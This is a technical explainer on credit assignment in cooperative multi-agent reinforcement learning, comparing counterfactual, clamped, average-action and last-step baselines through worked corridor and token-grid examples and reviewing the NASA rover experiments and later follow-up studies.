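Settling an agent's late choices before its early ones requires separate probabilities for each step. This wasn't possible for the agents in the token grid, because they chose by position alone and so used the same probabilities on early and late visits to a square.

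Long episodes also make the baseline go out of date faster. The probability of an action sequence is a product of one probability per step, so small changes compound. If an agent raises its probability of going North from 0.5 to 0.55 at every step, a sequence of ten moves North becomes 2.6 times as likely, and a sequence of 32 becomes 21 times as likely.

Teammates that can react to the agent add another feedback loop, because the agent's utility affects their behaviour, which is part of its training data. Wolpert points out that in a game with several stages, a new utility changes the agent's actions at each stage, which usually changes what the other agents do at later stages.

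### Fixing the probabilities or leaving them out

The simplest way to remove this circular dependence is to keep the baseline's probabilities fixed. Tumer and Agogino mention this option, and in their experiments they gave equal probability to each action available at the latest step.

Wolpert gives this approach a formal basis. His version of the expected-action utility averages G over the agent's actions, using any weighting f the designer chooses. The earlier learnability result also holds for this version if the noise is averaged with f too. The theorem isn't circular, because f doesn't have to be the agent's policy. But if the agent's behaviour moves away from f, the weights in the average no longer match how often the agent takes each action.

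The earlier example of two rovers acting for one step shows how much this can matter. Rover 2 picks each of its three actions a third of the time. The table gives the variance of rover 1's score when rover 1's action is fixed, averaged over its actions according to how often it takes each one.

| Rover 1's probabilities of North, South and home | Baseline with current probabilities | Baseline with equal probabilities | No baseline |
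|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 13.8 |
| 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 | 2.4 | 8.9 | 21.2 |

While rover 1 still varies its actions, equal probabilities are nearly as good as the correct ones. Once it has settled on South, equal probabilities leave almost four times as much noise as the correct ones, but still less than half the noise of G alone.

A compromise is to estimate the weighting from the agent's past moves. Wolpert gives the example of a tournament in which players meet the same opponents repeatedly. A player could use its average payoff from earlier rounds against an opponent as the baseline for the next round against that opponent. This keeps the baseline closer to the right average than permanently fixed probabilities would. However, the player's utility and behaviour still depend on each other, though with a delay, and the opponent may have changed since the earlier rounds.

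In 2001, Wolpert and Tumer acknowledged that there were ways around the problem but thought it was often easier to use a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's probabilities, such as the clamped utility. Clamping to one of the agent's own actions is the case in which f puts all its weight on that action. This baseline never goes out of date, but it may be far from the average it replaces.

### Updating explicit distributions together

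The circle is easier to handle if the designer treats the agents' probabilities as the quantities to be optimised. Wolpert, Bieniawski and Bandari, in *Distributed Control by Lagrangian Steepest Descent*, developed such a method, which belongs to a family now known as probability collectives. Each agent i has an explicit probability distribution q_i over its actions and draws its action from it independently of the others. The method searches for the distributions that maximise

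β × (average of G) + entropy

Entropy measures how evenly the distributions spread over the available actions. The number β sets how much G matters compared with this spread, and plays the part of 1/T in softmax. (The paper treats G as a cost to be minimised, so the signs here are reversed.) At a solution, the agents' distributions satisfy

q_i(a) ∝ exp[β × (average of G when agent i chooses a)]

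where the average uses the other agents' distributions. With β = 4, these are the two equations of the matching example. Wolpert and colleagues show that at least one solution exists for every β, using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the result on which Nash based a proof that games have equilibria. They also show how a symmetric game can have several. If renaming the actions leaves G unchanged, renaming them in one solution gives another, just as it turns 0.98 into 0.02 in the matching example.

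The method approaches a solution in small steps:

1. All agents draw actions repeatedly from their current distributions, which stay fixed for a block of trials.
2. Each agent uses the results to estimate the average of G for each of its own actions.
3. For each action a, the agent computes β × (average of G) − ln q_i(a), and subtracts the mean of this quantity over all its actions. It then changes q_i(a) by a small multiple of the result.
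4. The agents start a new block with the new distributions. Over time, the designer raises β, so that the distributions concentrate on good actions.

Because the agent's probabilities are explicit and stay fixed during a block, a baseline can use them exactly, and all the scores in a block are comparable. The small steps also prevent the endless swapping in the matching example, where both agents jumped straight to their best responses at the same time. Wolpert and colleagues note that such simultaneous jumps are not guaranteed to improve the quantity the method optimises. An agent can safely jump if it is the only one changing its distribution, because it has a single best distribution when the others are fixed.

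Estimates from random trials are noisy, and Wolpert and colleagues warn that the blocks may have to be so long that the method becomes "prohibitively slow". They suggest replacing G with a less noisy utility for each agent, such as a counterfactual utility. They also reuse results from earlier blocks, giving older results exponentially less weight. This allows much shorter blocks, but it mixes in data from distributions that the agents have already abandoned. A short block may also contain no trials of some action, in which case the agent has to try it deliberately.

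When several agents change at once, the search can also stop at a local optimum, such as the solution worth 0.71 in the matching example. Because the agents draw their actions independently, their distributions can't represent an agreement such as "both take the first action or both take the second, with equal probability". Physicists make a similar simplification in mean-field theory, replacing the interactions among many particles with an average effect on each one. *Distributed Constrained Optimization with Semicoordinate Transformations* (2008) treats mean-field theory as an instance of probability collectives.

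### Following the policy gradient

A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy directly and doesn't have to store a value for each action. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, and the gradient, written ∇, lists how fast a quantity changes as each parameter increases. After the agent takes an action a, the method moves the parameters in the direction

∇log π(a) × U(a, o)

where π(a) is the probability of the action. The first factor is the direction that makes the action more likely, and the second determines how far to move and whether to reverse the direction. Over many trials, actions with high scores become more likely.

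To see what a baseline does to the average movement, keep the other agents' actions *o* fixed and average over the agent's own. Since ∇log π(a) = ∇π(a)/π(a), the part that involves the baseline is

Σ π(a) × ∇log π(a) × B(o) = B(o) × Σ ∇π(a)

= B(o) × ∇Σ π(a)

= B(o) × ∇1 = 0

The last line follows because the probabilities always sum to one. Raising one action's probability lowers the total probability of the others, so adding the same number to every score changes the policy in ways that cancel on average. The result holds for each *o*, so it also holds for the average over all *o*.

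In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues used this argument to revive the expected-action baseline. They observed that the baseline leads to a self-consistency problem when agents learn values, but not when they follow policy gradients. The baseline can depend on the current policy because it adds zero to the gradient on average, whatever its value. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise explains that the baseline doesn't bias the gradient because it doesn't depend on the agent's own action.

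The method must treat the baseline as a fixed number during each update. If the baseline followed the policy, maximising the average expected-action utility would achieve nothing, because that average would always be the average of G minus itself, which is zero. In the first row of the A, B, C table, for example, it is 0.8 × (−1.6) + 0.1 × 4.4 + 0.1 × 8.4 = 0.

If the agent in that row uses softmax at a temperature of 1 and has one adjustable parameter per action, the average movement is −1.28 for A, +0.44 for B and +0.84 for C. These averages are the same with any baseline, including 1.6, or with none. Each update also uses new scores, so the agent never compares last week's score of 4.4 with today's 0.7.

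The derivation concerns only the average update, and single updates can still be very noisy. The baseline doesn't always reduce this variance, although Foerster and colleagues say that it does. In the second row of the table, where the agent chooses C 90% of the time, the variance of an update, summed over the three parameters, is 3.8 without a baseline and 7.7 with the expected-action baseline. Actions A and B are rare there, and a rare action moves the parameters a lot when it occurs. The baseline of 9.3 gives these actions scores far from zero, which makes the movement even larger.

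The baseline helps when most of the noise comes from teammates. If 100 teammates acting at random each add a point to G or subtract one, the variance rises to 22.3 without the baseline but stays at 7.7 with it. The expected-action baseline minimises the noise in the agent's score, but a different baseline may minimise the noise in its updates.

The derivation also requires the other agents' actions to be independent of the agent's current action. This is true of actions taken at the same step, but not of later actions by teammates that react to what the agent did. Suppose rover 1 either stays at home or goes South, with equal probability. Rover 2 watches, then goes North if rover 1 stayed at home and stays at home if rover 1 went South.

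| Rover 1 | Rover 2's response | G | Baseline with rover 2's move kept fixed | Score of rover 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | North | 10 | ½ × 10 + ½ × 16 = 13 | −3 |
| South | Home | 6 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 6 = 3 | 3 |

The team does better when rover 1 stays at home, but going South gets the higher score. The baseline depends on rover 2's move, which depends on rover 1's action, so the baseline's contribution to the gradient no longer averages to zero. Foerster and colleagues avoid this by changing only the agent's action at the current step, keeping the other agents' simultaneous actions fixed, and averaging over everything that happens afterwards, including the other agents' reactions.

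The other agents' learning also remains a problem. The gradient is correct for the policies that produced the data, but once every agent has updated its policy, the data are out of date. The learner must then collect new episodes or correct for the difference. Foerster and colleagues prove that their method converges under several conditions, including that the policies change slowly enough, and more slowly than the estimates of future reward used to update them. Even then, the proof guarantees only a local optimum. In the version of the matching game where the second action earns 0.8, two agents that each start with a 40% chance of choosing the first action will follow the exact gradient to the second, and neither can improve the result by changing alone.

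## Varying only the last step

Tumer and colleagues avoided both the long list of sequences and the circular probabilities by averaging over only the four moves available at the current step, each with probability ¼. This takes almost no computation, but the baseline depends on the agent's own earlier moves, so a higher score for the agent no longer guarantees a better result for the team.

### One reward per step

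G rates a whole episode, while Q-learning adjusts an agent's behaviour after every move and so needs a number at every step. Tumer and Agogino obtain one by taking the difference between two values of G:

R_t = G(first t steps) − G(first t − 1 steps)

In the token grid, R_t is the value of the tokens that the whole team picks up at step t. The rewards for all T steps sum to G, because each intermediate value of G is added once and subtracted once.

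The same subtraction splits any other utility into per-step rewards. For the clamped utility with a null action, the agent's reward at step t is R_t minus what its teammates would have collected at that step in an episode without the agent. These rewards add up exactly to the clamped utility of the episode.

That holds only if the agent maximises the plain sum of its rewards. Many learners instead discount later rewards. In *COllective INtelligence with Sequences of Actions*, a follow-up study of the token grid, 't Hoen and Bohte used a discount factor of 0.95 per step. Suppose an agent takes a 10-point token that a teammate would have collected 20 steps later. Its clamped rewards are +10 now and −10 in 20 steps, which add up to zero, the correct total because the team gains nothing. With the discount, the later loss counts for only 3.6 points, so the agent appears to have gained 6.4 points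 for the team.

Researchers are still developing ways to divide a team's reward among agents and across time steps. *TAR2* (Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a division for tasks where the team reward is rare and delayed. It aims to give more frequent feedback without changing which policy is best.

### The formula and its cost

An exact version of the expected-action reward at step t would average R_t over every sequence of t moves, of which there are 4ᵗ. The *last-step approximation* averages over the four moves at step t alone:

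last-step reward = R_t − ¼ × Σ R_t(a′)

Here R_t(a′) is the reward the team would have received at step t if the agent had made the move a′ and its teammates had moved as they actually did. The sum runs over the moves up, down, left and right.

Suppose the four squares around a rover hold tokens worth 8, 4, 0 and 0, and no teammate is heading for them. The average is 3, so the four moves score +5, +1, −3 and −3.

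An episode of T steps requires 4T values of the step reward for each agent, instead of one value for each of the 4ᵀ sequences. That is 40 values for ten steps and 128 for 32 steps. A hundred agents training for 1,000 episodes of 32 steps need 12.8 million values, about a millionth of the operations the exact absorbing-square calculation would take.

Each value in the token grid is also very easy to find, since the program only has to check whether a neighbouring square still has its token. But Wolpert and a NASA colleague, John Lawson, worked on cases where a designer cannot re-run the system from altered starting conditions, which they say often takes a lot of computation. If the only way to find R_t(a′) is to simulate a step of the whole system, 100 agents with three untried moves each require 300 extra simulated steps for every real one.

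The approximation combines two separate choices. Looking only at the current step avoids the combinatorial explosion, and giving each move equal probability avoids the self-consistency problem because the probabilities stay fixed while the agent learns. A designer could instead look only at the current step but weight the moves by the agent's current probabilities, which would bring back the self-consistency problem for an agent that stores old scores.

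### Two agents in a corridor

A small example from both 2002 papers shows what can go wrong. Two agents share a corridor of six squares and can each move left or right for two steps. Agent 1 starts on square 1 and agent 2 on square 4. Square 3 has a token worth 10, and square 6 has one worth 5.

The best plan is for both agents to move right twice. Agent 1 reaches square 3 and agent 2 reaches square 6 at the second step, so G is 15. But agent 2 can also move left at the first step and take the 10-point token on square 3 before agent 1 arrives. The team then gets only 10, because agent 2 can no longer reach square 6 in time and agent 1 finds square 3 empty.

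Tumer and colleagues used the corridor to compare selfish agents with agents that receive the clamped utility. If agent 2 is selfish, it prefers to go left, where it collects 10 points instead of 5. Under the clamped utility, going left gives it 10 at the first step and −10 at the second, because agent 1 would have collected the token then. The total is 0, compared with 5 for moving right twice, so agent 2 correctly moves right.

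The papers don't include the expected-action utility for this example. If agent 1 moves right twice and agent 2's four sequences are equally likely, the exact baseline is (15 + 10 + 10 + 10)/4 = 11.25. Agent 2 therefore scores +3.75 for moving right twice and −1.25 for each of the other three sequences.

The last-step approximation gives a different result. Agent 2 has two available moves, each with probability ½. At the first step, the team collects 10 if agent 2 goes left and nothing if it goes right. The average is 5, so going left scores +5 and going right scores −5.

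At the second step, agent 1 arrives on square 3. If agent 2 went left at the first step, the token is gone and the team collects nothing, whatever agent 2 does. The average is also 0, so agent 2 scores 0. If agent 2 went right at the first step, the team collects 15 if it continues to square 6 and 10 if it turns back. The average is 12.5, so continuing scores +2.5 and turning back scores −2.5.

Adding the two steps gives +5 for left-left and −2.5 for right-right. The approximation has reversed their order, and agent 2 now prefers the same move as a selfish agent.

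### What happens to the agent's earlier moves?

This calculation keeps agent 2's first move in the baseline for the second step. After agent 2 has gone left, the baseline treats the token on square 3 as already collected. Tumer and colleagues' printed formula appears to work this way, because it uses the record of where all agents have been, including the agent being scored, to determine whether a token is still there. Their formula for the clamped reward, by contrast, removes that agent from the record.

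A different version leaves the agent's earlier moves out of the baseline and counts only its alternative moves at the current step. The first step doesn't change. At the second step, if agent 2 has gone left, the token on square 3 is now still there in the baseline for agent 1 to collect. The baseline equals 10 for either move, but the team collects nothing, so agent 2 scores −10. Its total is 5 − 10 = −5 for left-left and still −2.5 for right-right, so it again prefers to go right.

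Tumer and Agogino's formula could mean either of these or something else. It contains a symbol for the agent's alternative locations at all earlier steps, but they define it only for a single step. Taken literally as a sum over steps, it describes an agent that makes one extra move at the start and then repeats its actual moves one step late. The table gives the results for all three versions.

| Agent 2's moves | G | Exact utility | Last step, earlier move kept | Last step, earlier move left out | Earlier move varied too |
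|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 15 | +3.75 | −2.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Right, left | 10 | −1.25 | −7.5 | −7.5 | −2.5 |
| Left, right | 10 | −1.25 | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| Left, left | 10 | −1.25 | +5 | −5 | 0 |

Tumer and Agogino remark that the expected-action utility gives "similar results" to the clamped utility in the corridor, without reporting the numbers. Their remark is consistent with the exact utility and the last two columns, but not with the version that keeps the earlier move. This is some evidence of what they meant, though it doesn't establish which version their simulations used.

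None of the three approximations is factored, even in this small example. The last three rows have the same G, so they should have the same score, but every approximation gives right-left a lower score than the two sequences that start with left.

### Why the guarantee fails

The proof that a counterfactual utility is factored requires a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own actions. With the last-step approximation, each step has its own baseline, and all but the first depend on what the agent did before. Write a_1, a_2 and so on for the agent's moves. The total score is

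U = G − B_1(o) − B_2(o, a_1) − … − B_T(o, a_1, …, a_{T−1})

If the agent changes only its final move, all the baselines stay the same, and U changes by exactly as much as G. If it changes an earlier move, the later baselines may change too:

change in U = change in G − change in (B_2 + … + B_T)

In the corridor, switching from right-right to left-left lowers G by 5. If the second baseline keeps the earlier move, it falls from 12.5 to 0, so U rises by −5 + 12.5 = 7.5. Agent 2 has lowered its own later baseline by taking a token that agent 1 was about to collect. If the baseline leaves out the earlier move, it falls only from 12.5 to 10, and U falls by 2.5. U then ranks the two sequences correctly, but the penalty is half of what the team loses.

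The baseline still depends on the earlier moves even though it leaves them out, because they determine where the agent is and therefore which squares it could reach next.

Each reward remains aligned with the team's reward at the same step. Given what has already happened, a move that raises the agent's last-step reward raises R_t by the same amount. Problems arise when a move at one step affects other steps. In *Time-Extended Policies in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Tumer and Agogino (2004) make the general point that rewards that lead to good collaboration at one step may lead to poor collaboration at later ones, because the steps are strongly coupled.

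The clamped utility has a similar problem if it is computed one step at a time. In 't Hoen and Bohte's procedure, an agent lost points for picking up a token at the same step as a teammate, but not for taking one that a teammate would have reached later. They tried deducting the value of each token the agent took that its teammates would have collected at any point in the episode. This made learning faster on their test grid.

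However, the remedy overcorrects. In the corridor, it would deduct 10 points from agent 2 for taking the token on square 3, although the team gets those 10 points whichever agent takes it. The team loses only the 5-point token that agent 2 could have collected instead.

### How the value of a good position disappears

The approximation can also mislead an agent with no teammates. Suppose a rover starts at a fork and moves twice. One branch leads immediately to a rock worth 4 points, with nothing beyond it. The other is an empty track to a junction with two exits, each leading to a rock worth 10. The rover should take the track, since it will then get 10 points whichever exit it chooses.

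| First move | Reward at step 1 | Average at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | Average at step 2 | Total last-step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the rock worth 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Along the track | 0 | 2 | 10 | 10 | −2 |

The smaller rock gets the higher last-step score. Both exits from the junction are worth 10, so neither choice beats the average, and subtracting that average removes all the credit for reaching the junction. With equal probabilities, the exact expected-action baseline for the whole trip is 7, which gives the track +3 and the small rock −3.

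Removing one of the 10-point rocks lowers the average at the junction to 5. A rover that picks the remaining rock then scores +5 there and −2 + 5 = +3 in total, so it now prefers the track. Removing the rock makes the rover more willing to take the track, even though the far end is now worth less, because the score rewards it only for choosing well among the moves available at each step.

The problem is worst when the agent still acts at random. If the baseline keeps earlier moves as taken and the agent picks each later move with equal probability, its reward at every later step averages to zero, regardless of its position or earlier moves. The average total score of a move then equals its immediate last-step reward. In the corridor, agent 2 would on average score +5 for starting left and −5 for starting right, and neither average would reflect the 5-point token on square 6.

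Q-learning partly corrects this, because it values a position by the best move available there instead of the average of the moves. It adds the +2.5 for continuing to square 6, which raises the value of starting right from −5 to −2.5, still well below the +5 for starting left.

Agogino and Tumer reach a related conclusion in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems* by treating each state in a single agent's task as a separate decision-maker that chooses the agent's move from that state. Removing one of these decision-makers ends the episode with no further reward, so the difference utility of its choice is the sum of all rewards from that step onward. This utility gives full credit for later consequences, but it can be computed only after the episode ends.

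They then consider a utility that uses only the current and past choices, so that learning can happen immediately. All the later rewards drop out, leaving only the immediate reward, which is the same as discounting the future completely. They call this "clearly unacceptable in most domains". They add that the flaw was not obvious from the utility's definition, and that the utility had seemed promising because it was so easy to learn.

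The last-step approximation is slightly less short-sighted, because a Q-learner still adds up the rewards from later steps. But with both utilities, a clean signal about the current step can hide that the agent is learning the wrong thing about the episode.

### When the approximation does little harm

The last-step approximation is exact if the steps don't affect one another. Suppose agents choose among the same roads each morning, and yesterday's traffic doesn't affect today's. The baseline for each day then doesn't depend on an agent's earlier choices. The average over all sequences is the sum of the daily averages, so the total last-step score equals the exact expected-action utility with equal probabilities.

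It can also work when good immediate moves lead to good later ones. If token values rise steadily towards one side of a grid, each move towards that side earns more than the average available move, so the agent gets a useful signal at every step. The signal understates the team's gain from the whole sequence, but it still rewards moves in the right direction.

The risk is greater when an agent has to cross poor squares to reach rich ones, or when a teammate will soon collect what the agent could take now. Tumer and Agogino tested the utilities on a map where token values formed a slope, and on another that had its most valuable tokens in a far corner, a second group near the agents' starting point and little of value in between. They designed the second map so that agents would have to plan for the sum of their rewards, which makes it the harder test of the approximation.

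The approximate utility performed well on the token grid, but about the same as the simpler clamped utility. 't Hoen and Bohte left it out of their follow-up experiments for this reason and because it was much harder to implement, so their work does not test it independently.

### What equal probabilities add

As in the earlier example of two rovers acting for one step, equal weights leave more noise once an agent has made up its mind. To see how the error grows, suppose the agent chooses its favourite move with probability p and divides the rest evenly among the other three. Write R* for the team's reward at this step under the favourite move and R̄ for the average over the other three. The equal-weight baseline then falls short of the correctly weighted one by

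(p − ¼) × (R* − R̄)

The error is zero at first, when all four moves are equally likely, and reaches three-quarters of the difference R* − R̄ when the agent always makes the same move. This difference usually depends on what the teammates have done, so the error varies between episodes and adds noise, which a constant error would not.

For example, suppose the agent's favourite move leads to a 10-point token, but half the time a teammate has already taken it. The other three squares are empty. The table gives the variance of the agent's reward at this step with its own move held fixed, averaged over its moves and weighted by how often it makes each one.

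| Probability of the favourite move | Baseline with current probabilities | Baseline with equal probabilities | No baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| 0.97 | 0.7 | 13.7 | 24.3 |

The equal-weight baseline contains only a quarter of the token's value, so it removes less than half of the variation once the agent has settled on its move. If the errors at different steps are independent, their variances add up over the episode, so an agent that has settled on its move at all 32 steps accumulates noise from every step.

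Using the agent's current probabilities would reduce this noise, but it can make the errors in scoring early moves worse. Suppose agent 2 in the corridor goes right 90% of the time at each step, and the baseline holds its earlier move fixed. With current probabilities, left-left scores +9 and right-right scores −0.5, a gap of 9.5 points in the wrong direction. With equal probabilities, the gap is 7.5. As agent 2 becomes certain to continue to square 6 once it has gone right, the baseline with current probabilities rises to include the token's full value. The agent's reward for collecting the token then shrinks to zero, while going left at the first step still scores 10 points more than going right.

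## Comparing with a fixed or average action

A clamped utility avoids the last-step approximation's shifting baseline because the designer chooses a replacement for the agent's whole action sequence before the episode starts. As long as the teammates' sequences stay the same, the agent can't change the baseline, so the utility is factored for any replacement. The designer doesn't need to list the agent's possible sequences or know its action probabilities. But the utility is less learnable if the replacement is a poor substitute for the average.

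### Removing the agent

The simplest replacement is to do nothing at every step. On the token grid, Tumer and Agogino compute this baseline by deleting the agent's visits from the record and adding up the values of the tokens on the squares its teammates visited. The agent's utility is the total value of the tokens on squares that only it visited. If the agent picks up tokens worth 6 and 3, and a teammate later crosses the square where the 6 was, the agent's utility is 3.

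This takes very little computation. One table counting the visits to each square is enough for all the agents, because a square adds to an agent's utility only if that agent made all the visits to it.

### Averaging the action instead of the result

Wolpert and Tumer suggested replacing an agent's action with its average action, which should stay closer to the expected-action baseline. They write an action as a list of numbers, with a 1 for the action taken and a 0 for each of the others. An agent that takes the third of three actions has the list (0, 0, 1), and removing the agent gives (0, 0, 0). If it chooses all three equally often, its average action is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). No agent can take a third of each action, but it may still be possible to calculate G from these numbers.

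The expected-action baseline calculates G for every action and averages the results. The average-action baseline, which Wolpert and Tumer call a mean-field approximation, averages the actions first and calculates G once. The two baselines are equal if G is linear in the agent's numbers, meaning that a third of an action always has a third of its effect. Wolpert and Tumer expect the approximation to work well for other smooth functions too.

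The approximation can be wrong without making learning harder. Wolpert and Tumer tested it on versions of the El Farol bar problem, in which people choose a night to visit a bar and enjoy it less if it is too empty or too crowded. Suppose there are two nights, x visitors on the same night get x × (10 − x) points of enjoyment in total, and the agent chooses each night with probability ½.

| Other visitors on the two nights | Average of G over the agent's choices | G at the average action |
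|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 47 | 47.5 |
| 2 and 8 | 31 | 31.5 |

With this formula, the average-action baseline is always half a point too high, but a constant error adds no noise, so the baseline is as useful as the correct one. In Wolpert and Tumer's experiments, agents that compared their action with an average action did better for the team than agents that compared it with being absent.

### Why repeated visits cause errors

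On the token grid, the average-action baseline is exact for a single step. If an agent enters a free square with probability 0.25, both methods count a quarter of the square's token. Over several steps, the baseline can overestimate what the agent collects because it adds these fractions. If the agent has an independent 0.25 chance of entering the square at each of four steps, its average number of visits is 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the baseline treats the token as fully collected. The true chance that the agent enters at least once is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 0.68.

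The table shows the effect on learning if the token is worth 10 points and a teammate collects it half the time. It lists the baseline for this square when no teammate comes. When a teammate does come, the exact, average-action and removal baselines all equal 10. The last three columns show the variance that each method adds to the noise that remains with the exact baseline.

| Agent's chance at each of four steps | Exact baseline | Average-action baseline | Removal baseline | Added variance, average action | Added variance, removal | Added variance, no baseline |
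|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.8 | 10 | 0 | 2.5 | 11.7 | 2.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.15 | 21.3 |

In the first row, the average-action baseline is 10 whether or not a teammate comes, so subtracting it removes no noise. The baseline that removes the agent is even worse, because it is computed as if the agent never visits a square that it usually visits. In the second row, both baselines remove nearly all the noise, and the average-action baseline is almost perfect. Most squares on a large grid are like the second row, because one agent among a hundred rarely visits any particular square.

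This order can reverse when agents revisit squares. If an agent enters a square three times in 30% of episodes and never in the rest, it makes 0.9 visits on average. The average-action baseline then counts 90% of the token when it should count 30%, which is a larger error than leaving the agent out.

### How the NASA version depended on the agent's path

Tumer and Agogino averaged over the agent's actions one step at a time. They took the agent's actual position before each step and placed a quarter of the agent on each of the four squares it could reach next. An average action for a whole episode could instead start on the agent's first square and spread out from there, regardless of what the agent did. They decided against this because, without prior information about where the agent goes, its average path gives little information and the result is similar to removing the agent.

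They considered this a milder approximation than the one they made for the expected-action utility, reasoning that clamping to any fixed vector keeps the utility factored. But their vector isn't fixed, because it depends on where the agent has walked. In the earlier corridor with two tokens, this method gives agent 2 the same scores as the last-step version that also varies the earlier move. The method ranks the best sequence first but isn't factored.

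### The 2002 grid experiments

The two NASA papers tested these utilities on grids of different sizes, with a tenth as many agents as squares. The token values lay between 0 and 1. In the conference paper, Tumer and colleagues compared four scores for ten agents on a 10 × 10 grid and 100 agents on a 32 × 32 grid:

- the value of the tokens the agent itself picked up;
- the team utility G;
- the clamped utility with the agent removed;
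- the last-step approximation of the expected-action utility.

With ten agents, the clamped and last-step utilities both led to almost optimal results, and the larger grid gave a similar picture.

The longer paper added the average-action utility and tested all five scores with 40 agents on a 20 × 20 grid and 100 agents on a 32 × 32 grid. It used three maps, two of which appeared earlier. The corner map had its best tokens far from the start, and the incline map had a slope and, along one side, a ridge of fairly good tokens. The random map had one hill of valuable tokens for every three agents, with new positions in every trial.

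On the corner map with 40 agents, agents rewarded for their own tokens crowded into the corner and did worse than agents moving at random. Agents receiving G did only slightly better. Both groups got worse at first as they learned the wrong moves, and only those receiving G recovered. The last-step and removal utilities gave very good results, and the average-action utility gave nearly optimal ones. With 100 agents, the average-action utility was clearly better than the removal utility.

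The incline map helped the selfish agents most. The squares around the best tokens were valuable too, so even a crowd of agents heading the same way collected a lot. Agents with G also collected more, but they still did not learn to walk in the right direction. The change of map made no difference to agents with the clamped utilities. On the random map, the selfish agents did worse again because many poor areas lay between the hills, while agents with either clamped utility continued to do well.

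Tumer and Agogino also varied the number of agents from 10 to 100, enlarging the grid and lengthening the episodes to keep the task equally difficult. Performance with G dropped quickly as the team grew, but performance with the counterfactual utilities was not strongly affected.

Overall, the last-step utility performed no better than removal and "well below" the average-action utility. The likely cause is how it treats the agent's earlier steps. At the first step of an episode, the last-step and average-action baselines are identical, because each counts a quarter of every free token next to the agent, so any difference between them must come from what they assume about the agent's past moves.

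Suppose an agent takes a token that a teammate would have reached five steps later. As in the corridor, the agent is not penalized for this if the last-step baseline keeps the agent's real past. The average-action baseline has removed only a quarter of the token, so the agent gains ¾ of the token's value at first and loses ¾ when the teammate arrives. The total is zero, which is correct because the team gained nothing. This would explain the result, but neither paper tested it separately.

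### Repeating the experiment on other maps

't Hoen and Bohte repeated the ten-agent experiment in 2003 and found that the selfish agents had done badly partly because of their learning rate, which sets how far an agent moves its stored values towards each new result. Selfish agents collected about 40% of the available value with the original rate, but reached about 80% within 300 episodes with a constant rate of 0.1.

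The original learning rate started at 1 and fell to 0.2 only after 20,000 visits to the same square. An agent that makes ten moves in each of 1,000 episodes makes only 10,000 moves, so its rate stayed above 0.2 and its values kept changing sharply with each new result. The removal utility matched the published result in a typical good run, but its average over 100 runs was lower. Results on the original map are therefore weak evidence that agents need a counterfactual utility to cooperate.

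't Hoen and Bohte designed two harder maps to test cooperation more directly. One was a 10 × 10 grid with a token worth 1 on every square except the start. Eight agents made ten moves each, including diagonal ones, and had to spread out to collect as many tokens as possible. Selfish agents and agents with G both collected close to 80% of the possible total. The removal utility raised this only to 82%, because the agents had learned to walk in loops.

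The loops came from the penalty for picking up a token at the same step as a teammate. The program penalized the agent by the token's full value, although the clamped utility formula gives a score of zero in this case. Retracing its own path carried no penalty, so the agent chose that over exploring squares where it might meet a teammate.

Their solution was a second penalty, which subtracts a token's value from the agent's score if the agent returns to the square where it collected that token. This produced nearly optimal results, but the penalty can also lower an agent's score for a move that raises G. Suppose a rover has to cross a square where it already collected a token worth 3 to reach another token worth 2. The rover would score −1 for the detour, even though the team gains 2 points. On an open grid with diagonal moves, the rover can usually find another route. 't Hoen and Bohte add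 that crowded grids may need a larger penalty to make agents explore past their teammates, so the designer would have to tune the penalty for each task.

The other map put tokens of different values along the edge of an 11 × 11 grid. As 't Hoen and Bohte explain in a short summary of the work, eight agents had five moves each and could collect all the tokens only if each went for a different one. Selfish agents competed for the best tokens and reached at most about 50% of the total value. Agents with G reached about 70%, even after 50,000 episodes. Agents with the removal utility and the revisiting penalty learned to collect them all. This is better evidence for counterfactual scores than the original map, though it tests the clamped utility together with two added penalties.

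't Hoen and Bohte also made learning faster by having each agent practise two or three times against the same recording of its teammates' moves. Passing each reward back along the agent's recent path helped too. Both improvements suggest that, even with a good score, the learner must still be able to connect early moves with later results.

### Removing an agent without running the system again

On the token grid, a designer can delete an agent from the record because its teammates would have taken the same paths without it. Other systems don't allow this. If one of 50 controllers opens a valve, the pressure may change throughout a network of pipes, so the designer may have to simulate the episode again for each controller. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) therefore says that such utilities require a complete reward function or a simulator that can be reset, and warns that the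 choice of replacement action can cause problems.

Wolpert and Lawson, in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, found a way to avoid these extra runs. The agents act at the start of an episode, and the system then evolves by a Markovian rule, meaning that each state depends only on the one before. In the simplest case the rule is linear, so the outcome is a matrix C multiplied by the list x of initial actions. Column i of the matrix shows how one unit of agent i's action changes each part of the outcome. Setting that action to zero therefore gives

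outcome without agent i = observed outcome − x_i × (column i of C)

For example, suppose two controllers choose the settings x_1 = 4 and x_2 = 2, and the system ends with these two pressures:

first pressure = x_1 + 0.5 × x_2 = 5

second pressure = 0.2 × x_1 + x_2 = 2.8

Controller 1's column is (1, 0.2), so its contribution is 4 × (1, 0.2) = (4, 0.8). Subtracting this from the observed pressures leaves (1, 2), which is what a new run with x_1 = 0 would produce. Controller 1's utility is G(5, 2.8) − G(1, 2), and G doesn't have to be linear. Longer episodes need no extra work once the designer knows C, because applying a linear rule many times still gives a linear result.

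The method is harder to use when the rule isn't linear. If the rule contains products of two variables, Wolpert and Lawson treat each product as a new variable, which makes the rule linear again. Removing an agent then means subtracting every product in which it appears, about 50 terms for 50 agents. A general rule for 50 on-off variables would need 2⁵⁰ terms, or about 10¹⁵, so the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of agents instead of the number of steps. For smooth rules, Wolpert and Lawson suggest using a Taylor series to estimate the effect of a small change in an agent's action from the slope of the outcome.

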